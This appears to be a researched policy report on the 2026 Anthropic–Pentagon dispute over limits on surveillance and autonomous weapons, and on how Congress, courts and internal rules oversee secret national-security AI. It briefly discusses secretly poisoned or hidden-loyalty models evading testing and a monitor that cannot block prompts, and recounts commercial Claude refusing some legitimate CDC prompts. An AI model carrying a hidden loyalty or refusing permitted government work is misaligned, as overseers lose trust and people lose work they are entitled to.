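Anthropic publicly refused a Pentagon demand in February 2026 and then sued, whereas the telegraph company ITT quietly gave in to the Army in 1945. Within months, the lawsuits put sworn statements, the Pentagon's internal justification and emails between the negotiators on the record.

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin ruled largely for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she relied on.

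### Claude on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work.

Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than it gave the public, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

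Both limits existed only in writing, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Once a model was running on a Pentagon system, the company could not alter it or switch it off, and could only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before installing.

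### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff and contractors. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

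Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given how grave mistakes could be. He presented both limits as advice about what the models could safely do, although Anthropic also said that dropping them would betray its founding purpose. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

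Michael argued publicly that elected officials should set the limits, but he gave more practical reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that terms stricter than the law could constrain military operations, and that Anthropic had wanted "an approval role". He later explained this phrase by describing a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also wrote in the memo that Anthropic had taken the dispute to the press during private talks, and that its leaders had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He concluded that a supplier this hostile might disable its models or secretly alter them in wartime, and that AI is too opaque for the Pentagon to rule out hidden flaws.

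Some of the government's case is persuasive, since no commander would want to telephone a company in the middle of a battle. The government also pointed to an incident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked to fix the problem and nothing suggests malice, but a supplier's settings had obstructed legitimate government work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

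The memo's argument about sabotage is weaker. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation in question.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a "supply chain risk" and cutting it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

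Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have barred a contractor from using Claude for its own bookkeeping.

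Michael wrote his memo one business day later, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Within days, other agencies had already cancelled or suspended their use of Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department and the nuclear weapons agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

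### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The company had to challenge each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

| | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Lin's district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
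| Emergency ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government's appeal against the March ruling, on hold in August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed 13 October |

Lin's preliminary injunction in March left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. She objected to the government punishing Anthropic, and in August she ruled that it had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The government had also blacklisted Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond.

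She held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law either. Congress had defined a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin read this as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The Pentagon's own rules also called for a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of less drastic options that the law required.

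The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and by the summer the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach a model already in use. It now feared only that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin answered that other suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it.

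This is a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but testing is not complete protection, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass every test, as Forethought's scenarios illustrate. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas noted that the military would need a new model within about three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), so the version already installed mattered less to him than the next one. His colleague Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

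The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon far more latitude than Lin had. In April, MeriTalk reported, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the supply of vital technology during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

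Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

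For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on those systems, but the wider boycott has failed. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. The Justice Department also told Lin's court that the designation under the 2010 law did not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

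The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as a saboteur. In April, the White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

### What the replacement deals allow

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor, so his claim needs to be checked against the deal's terms.

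Under an any-lawful-use clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, and on a classified network they may be the only ones. The clause also does not close gaps in the law. The Cato Institute points to one that lets agencies buy from brokers bulk data that they could not otherwise obtain.

OpenAI accepted the clause and then added limits. It published contract wording that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's prohibition would have applied even where the law and the Pentagon allowed such a weapon. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules in force when the parties signed it, so a later change of policy would not weaken the limit.

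The limits on Americans' data are stricter. After public criticism of its deal, OpenAI announced in early March that the bar on deliberate surveillance of Americans would also cover the use of personal data bought from brokers. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its models without a new agreement. The second limit may matter more, since the NSA ran all three of the surveillance programmes exposed in earlier scandals. But a new agreement would remove that limit, possibly without the public's knowledge. In May, officials said the NSA could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT because of old chips, which suggests that the agency already had permission to use the models or expected to get it.

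Less is public about Google's and xAI's terms. Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, so both companies have presumably accepted the clause. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its competitors had never raised the same concerns and would never hold a veto. Google and xAI may still have negotiated their own safeguards, as OpenAI did.

The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who decides which uses are acceptable than about a supplier interfering in an operation. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, so it kept more technical control than Anthropic had. If interference had been the Pentagon's main fear, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

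### Moving the military off Claude

The military had relied on Claude alone for its classified work. Michael said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any single model could fall behind its competitors. On 10 September he told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, as Vincent reported. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier.

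The original 180 days ended at the start of that month, so the last tenth was already slightly late. There seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the new date.

Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had good reason to present the change as a success. An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the difference in time is not a fair comparison of the models.

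The Pentagon was also adding models adapted for military users to GenAI.mil, a platform that can hold sensitive but not classified information. ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT Mil looks much like the commercial product and helps with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Pentagon has disclosed much less about the separate models that replaced Claude on classified networks.

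### Who checked whom

Anthropic withheld consent for two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon replaced the company with suppliers that accepted the clause. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything. There is no evidence that the Pentagon had used Claude for either purpose or was about to, so this case does not establish whether the company's fears were justified.

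The refusal still had some effect because it made the clause a public issue. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days, amid criticism that would have been very unlikely if Anthropic had signed quietly. Anthropic's terms must also have mattered to the Pentagon. Officials could have kept the old contract and ignored it, since Anthropic could not have detected a violation. They spent months trying to change the wording instead, perhaps because their own lawyers and contractors would have enforced the contract.

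The state checked the company far more effectively. It dropped its only supplier of classified AI in about seven months, during a war and without owning a frontier model. It could do this because at least three competitors wanted the work. Toh and Mullins conclude from the dispute that the military should depend less on companies, but having several suppliers solved much of the immediate problem.

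The Pentagon also went well beyond changing suppliers. Cancelling the contract would have been enough to end Anthropic's influence over military operations, but the attempted boycott would also have punished the company in commercial markets and warned other labs not to refuse. Lin blocked the boycott, providing a check on the government that Anthropic could not. Her ruling depended on the retaliation being public, since she relied heavily on posts by Trump and Hegseth. A government that quietly stopped giving contracts to a critic would leave far less evidence.

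### If the Pentagon had owned its compute and a model

Owning the chips would have changed little for the Pentagon. Anthropic already could not switch Claude off on the machines the Pentagon was using, so government-owned chips were not needed to prevent that. The contract would have imposed the same two limits, and the next version of Claude would still have come from Anthropic. Government-owned chips would offer more protection against a supplier like OpenAI, which runs its models itself.

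If the Pentagon had owned a model, it would have had no usage terms to negotiate and no supplier to distrust, and it could have trained and updated the model itself. If that model had been good enough, the Pentagon could have dropped Claude in days instead of months. That is an advantage for a military at war, and supporters of state-held compute can fairly cite the seven months as a drawback of depending on an outside supplier.

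But there would also have been no refusal. Hegseth's January order shows what the Pentagon's internal rule would have been, and applying it to surveillance and weapons would have been an administrative decision made on a classified network. An engineer who objected could have resigned, but could not have published the negotiating position or sued over a lost contract. The public knows much of what it does about these limits because an outside company objected.

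The case shows that a government can escape a lab's conditions without owning a model, at least while other labs will sell to it, and that one lab's moral objections can't be relied on to keep a capability from the state. It does not show what would happen if one lab were far ahead or if all of them refused. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he would have tried compulsion, but he never carried it out, so no court has ruled on whether the law could force a lab to drop its limits.

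Neither court decided whether the military should be free to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin wrote in March that such questions were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The Cato Institute thinks Congress should answer them by setting rules on what the government may do with data and on decisions to use lethal force. Until Congress does, the Pentagon's policies and its contracts with willing suppliers will largely fill the gaps in existing law.

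## What Congress and the courts can see and stop

Congress and the courts have stronger powers over secret programmes than any AI company has. Congress can demand information and cut off money, and a judge can order an agency to stop. But members of Congress can ask only about programmes they know of, and judges can rule only on cases that someone brings.

### What agencies must tell Congress

Congress's most important rule is in the National Security Act, which since 1980 has required intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The phrase comes from an earlier rule on what the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had to be told. Agencies must tell the committees about significant activities in advance, and the president must ensure that illegal ones are reported promptly. But agencies may withhold details to protect sensitive sources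 and methods. The law also doesn't define "significant" or set a penalty for failing to report.

In June 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, learned of a counterterrorism programme that the agency had kept from the congressional intelligence committees for almost eight years. He cancelled it and told the committees the next day. They had been entitled to the information but had not known what to ask for.

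Stricter rules apply to covert action, which means operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must sign a written "finding" that the operation is necessary, and the intelligence committees normally receive it before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. A finding cannot authorise anything illegal. The law also bans covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media, so a president could not lawfully use the CIA's AI for a secret propaganda campaign at home. However, very few outsiders would be able to notice such a campaign.

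Members of Congress who attend the most restricted briefings often cannot consult their staff. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was briefed on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to the vice-president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme without advice. A briefing on an AI system would probably be harder to follow.

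The Pentagon has separate duties for special access programmes, which are open to fewer people than their classification level alone would allow. It must notify the armed services committees and the defence appropriators 30 days before starting one, and report on all of them every year. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can leave details out of the report and give them only to the senior member from each party on each committee.

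Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their aides do. Cleared committee staff do most of the detailed work, including on the classified annexes that list secret spending line by line. Members outside the committees can generally read the intelligence annex in a secure room, but often without an aide who could explain it. Deeks writes in Just Security that thin staffing, limited expertise and politics hinder this work in Congress. In 2025 she also called for a law requiring the executive to report on its use of national security AI, because existing reporting requirements cover subjects such as cyber operations and surveillance orders, not AI itself.

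### The power to withhold money

Congress can also refuse to pay for a programme or attach conditions to the money. The 2026 defence policy act holds back some funds for a military command-and-control project until the defence secretary provides a framework for measuring its progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the Senate's draft for 2027, which would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

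The closest precedent for secret AI is Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that began in 2002. Its designers wanted to search financial, travel, medical and other records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. The press found out, and Congress cut off its funding in September 2003. The same law allowed agencies to keep using some of the software in a programme described only in a classified annex, provided they used it abroad or against people who were not American citizens. The public cannot check how well they kept to that condition.

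In his letter, written two months before the cut, Rockefeller said the NSA's programme had reminded him of Total Information Awareness. Congress stopped Total Information Awareness, which the public knew about, but the NSA's secret programme continued for years.

Congress normally reconsiders spending every year, so an agency that misleads it risks losing next year's money. That threat would be weaker for the Pentagon's AI request, because almost all of it depended on reconciliation, and reconciliation money usually lasts longer. The defence money in the 2025 reconciliation law, for example, remains available until September 2029. To take it back, Congress would have to pass another law, which the president could veto.

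Conditions are also harder to attach to money passed through reconciliation. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision of a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. A requirement to report on AI surveillance, or a ban on using the new computers to monitor Americans, would be an obvious target. Congress would still control yearly funding to run the computers, but it would have paid for the chips before learning much about their use.

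The Senate Appropriations Committee has added reporting requirements to its 2027 bill because the administration sends budget details late, though the committee noted a modest improvement this year.

### The FISA court and Section 702

The FISA court has eleven federal judges, chosen by the chief justice. They normally hear only from the government, and from 1979 through 2012 they rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. The low rejection rate makes the court look more compliant than it is, because its questions often lead the government to change a request. In the summer of 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially in this way.

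In 2011 a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that part of the NSA's collection violated the Fourth Amendment, and the agency changed its procedures. The judge complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major collection programme.

Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside advisers with security clearances, including lawyers who can argue against the government and experts who can explain technology. It should normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, but it can decide not to. The advisers have no client and cannot appeal if they lose.

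The 2011 ruling concerned Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. Section 702 lets agencies compel American phone, internet and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The court approves the rules once a year rather than each target, and there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

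Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they run out. The court reportedly approved the latest order in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. In June, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

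Democratic support for renewing the surveillance law collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to temporarily lead the intelligence director's office, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Congress can evidently withhold a surveillance power because it distrusts the people who would use it. But the top Democrats on both intelligence committees now want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden is holding out for major reforms. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that one plan was to add the renewal to the annual defence policy bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

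Even the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee have struggled to get the March order published. The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat asked the administration in the spring to release the order within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December.

### Data the government buys

Agencies can avoid the FISA court by buying data. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers resell the records. Federal law generally stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customer records to the government, but it does not stop brokers from selling them.

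In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not think this ruling covered data it could buy. It said its staff had received permission to search Americans' location data five times in two and a half years. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ruling covers purchased data.

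The gap was still open on 12 November 2026, when more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to close what they call the "data broker loophole", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The warrant requirement that Congress is debating for Section 702 searches would not by itself cover purchased data.

### Why lawsuits rarely get far

People who suspect the government is watching them usually cannot prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They regularly spoke to people abroad who were likely targets, and some had paid to travel to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that plaintiffs cannot create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance they only suspect.

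The government had argued that someone else could challenge the law in court, because prosecutors must tell defendants when they use evidence gathered under it. Prosecutors began giving that notice only after the ruling. Agron Hasbajrami, who had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists, later received one. In early 2025, the judge in his case became the first to rule that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's messages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith, and the case went to an appeals court.

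Defenders of Section 702 think the judge was wrong. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Section 702* that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The FISA court has agreed four times that such a search is not a new event under the Fourth Amendment.

A plaintiff who can show surveillance may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a case if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a case where the Air Force had refused to give its accident report to the widows of three men killed in a plane crash. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little that looked like a military secret.

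The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, got further than the *Clapper* plaintiffs because it has so much internet traffic that the NSA had very likely copied some of it. In 2021 an appeals court accepted that it had enough evidence to continue on that point, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without disclosing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

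### What the authorisation acts do about AI

The most useful new rule for the public in the 2026 defence policy act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it waives its review process for an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, though a classified annex can hold further details. The act also orders a team to develop a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, and a committee of senior officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work.

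Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find weaknesses in both the planning committee and the assessment team. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months. The deadline for creating it was 1 April, but by the end of June there was no public sign that it existed. The team has until June 2027 to finish its method and until January 2028 to apply it, by which time the labs will have released many more models.

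The assessment requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. This is a serious gap for secret AI, because Forethought fears that a small group will have exclusive access, and such a group would fall well below the threshold.

The intelligence part of the 2026 act requires standards for testing common uses of AI, including whether those uses are lawful. It also encourages agencies to share existing systems, so a model that Congress examined in one agency might do different work in another.

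The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would go further by turning the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and military AI into law, so that officials could no longer rewrite the rules on their own. Systems would have to record how they chose targets and allow people to intervene, and AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. The office that would test the weapons also faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

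None of this was law by early December. In July, an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed because it got 50 votes to 46 and needed 60, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784*. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The House intelligence committee's separate bill for 2027 would forbid agencies to hide financial information from the intelligence committees, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. The committee's members evidently thought agencies' general duty to keep them informed was not enough.

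The committees also want the agencies to use more AI. The House intelligence bill would greatly increase funding for access to frontier models. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a study of how to run more commercial software on classified networks, and a plan for private data centres on military bases. That enthusiasm could weaken their oversight, as critics thought had happened with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

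### A location-tracking programme, step by step

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a broker's records of where 50 million American phones have been, and thirty analysts use a model on secret government computers to pick out phones whose movements resemble those of people who meet foreign spies. Under the law in early December 2026, the main outside check would be the intelligence committees.

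| Who might have a role | Provision | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| FISA court | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Probably nothing, because the agency buys the data instead of intercepting it or compelling a company to supply it |
| President | National Security Act, covert action | No finding, because the agency is gathering intelligence and not influencing events abroad |
| Intelligence committees | National Security Act, duty to inform | The agency must tell them, but largely decides how much detail to give |
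| Defence committees | Special access law | They get 30 days' notice if this is a special access programme; otherwise they may see only budget papers |
| Pentagon's AI assessment team | 2026 defence policy act | No required assessment, because the system has fewer than 500 users |
| Phone owners | No notice requirement for individuals | Nobody has to tell them |

The agency might describe the programme to the intelligence committees as "analysis of commercial data". A well-informed aide could ask whose data it was, and the members could then hold a closed hearing, demand the legal opinion and try to cut the following year's funding, but they could not order the agency to stop. If the data cost only a few million dollars, it might not appear separately in the budget, and the agency would not need to request new chips if the model ran on a computer that Congress had already funded.

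A phone owner who merely suspected the programme would probably lose for lack of standing under *Clapper*. If a leaked contract showed that the agency had bought every record from a particular weather app, the app's users could show that the agency had their data and argue that *Carpenter* requires a warrant. The government would reply that anyone could have bought the records, and might also claim that explaining how the model chose people would reveal secret methods. Even with the leak, the state secrets privilege would most likely end the case.

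A criminal defendant might do better, but only if prosecutors used the location data in court. FISA's requirement to notify defendants would probably not apply to data the agency had bought. If the model's output led the FBI to watch someone and gather new evidence, the defendant might never learn how the investigation began.

Suppose an official tells the model to look for people who organise protests against the president. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to keep records of how Americans use their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. The agency would also have to report any illegal activity to the intelligence committees, but its own lawyers would first have to recognise it as illegal. Congress would see no sign of the change in the budget, because only the instructions to the model would be different.

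### The case for oversight behind closed doors

Some secrecy is necessary. A foreign spy who learned which apps the agency bought data from could delete them. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure does not show how much of the information was available elsewhere, but it helps explain why members of both parties who see the intelligence want to keep the law.

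Members of the intelligence committees can also read classified court orders and spending plans, question officials in private, and demand changes without alerting an adversary. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee say the 2024 renewal of Section 702 made more than 50 reforms to protect Americans and improve the FBI's poor compliance record. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' data fell 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. This suggests that pressure from overseers can change what an agency does even while most of the details stay secret.

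The figures may miss some searches, because Goitein (2026), a critic of the law at the Brennan Center, told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track every search. AI could also make the count less meaningful. The law defines a search as using terms to retrieve Americans' communications, and a model that read and summarised every message as it arrived might not meet that definition.

Legislators who find something wrong have a lawful way to tell the public. Since 1976 the Senate intelligence committee has been able to vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to overrule a president. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, though their colleagues can punish them or remove them from the committee.

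## What internal rules, auditors, whistleblowers and the press add

Congressional committees often learn what to ask an agency from an auditor, an employee or a reporter. The executive branch also writes rules for its own use of AI. These can be stricter than the law, but presidents and defence secretaries can change them without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump withdrew the most specific ones.

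### The president's rules

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. A framework published with it barred military and intelligence agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing humans from the steps by which a president orders the use of nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep a yearly inventory, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive some safeguards.

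Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the list of banned uses. The new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but does not define these terms. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little information on how to protect rights in practice.

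The change may matter less than it seems for surveillance of political activity, because the Constitution and the Privacy Act already restrict it. But the ban on inferring political views from someone's face or voice has no obvious equivalent in statute, so an agency's lawyers might now approve the practice.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up adoption while preserving "clear lines of accountability". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and the June order on frontier models as signs of greater caution. The memorandum does require officials to develop standard testing methods and ensure that people can monitor and correct AI systems. It also holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, but gives nobody a right to sue if they fail.

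The same memorandum calls for more high-security AI computing facilities and for exchanges through which agencies would share data and models. It gave officials until 3 September to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. The administration does not appear to have published the policy by early December.

A president may also be able to set such rules aside in secret. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, not violated it. If the same reasoning applies to memorandums, the published text may not be the rule agencies are following.

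### Autonomous weapons and the civilian rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last updated in 2023. It allows weapons that choose their own targets, provided commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before deployment, but the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when the military urgently needs a weapon.

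Defense Department officials have not disclosed the results of the department's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. They repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected one.

Trump's June memorandum also ordered a rewrite of the directive by early September. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it does not need their approval.

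Civilian agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses and apply minimum safeguards to high-impact ones. These rules do not cover national security systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has noted that the Pentagon is exempt from the inventory requirement.

| Rule | Condition in early December 2026 | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
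| 2024 memorandum and banned uses | Rescinded | The president could restore them |
| June 2026 memorandum | In force | The president |
| New policy for national security systems | Due in September, apparently unpublished | The White House budget office and an interagency committee |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version apparently in force, rewrite overdue | Pentagon leaders |
| Civilian safeguards and inventories | In force, with national security exemptions | Congress or the White House budget office |

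### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon follows its own rules under "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 the division running the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

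The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of generative AI tools. Staff in four parts of the Pentagon said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during those months. The Pentagon set itself 64 lines of work in 2022, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

GAO also surveyed ten military services, commands and agencies in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI. Four had not identified the operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The sample did not include the NSA and is too small to represent the whole Pentagon, which had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the real number was probably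 higher.

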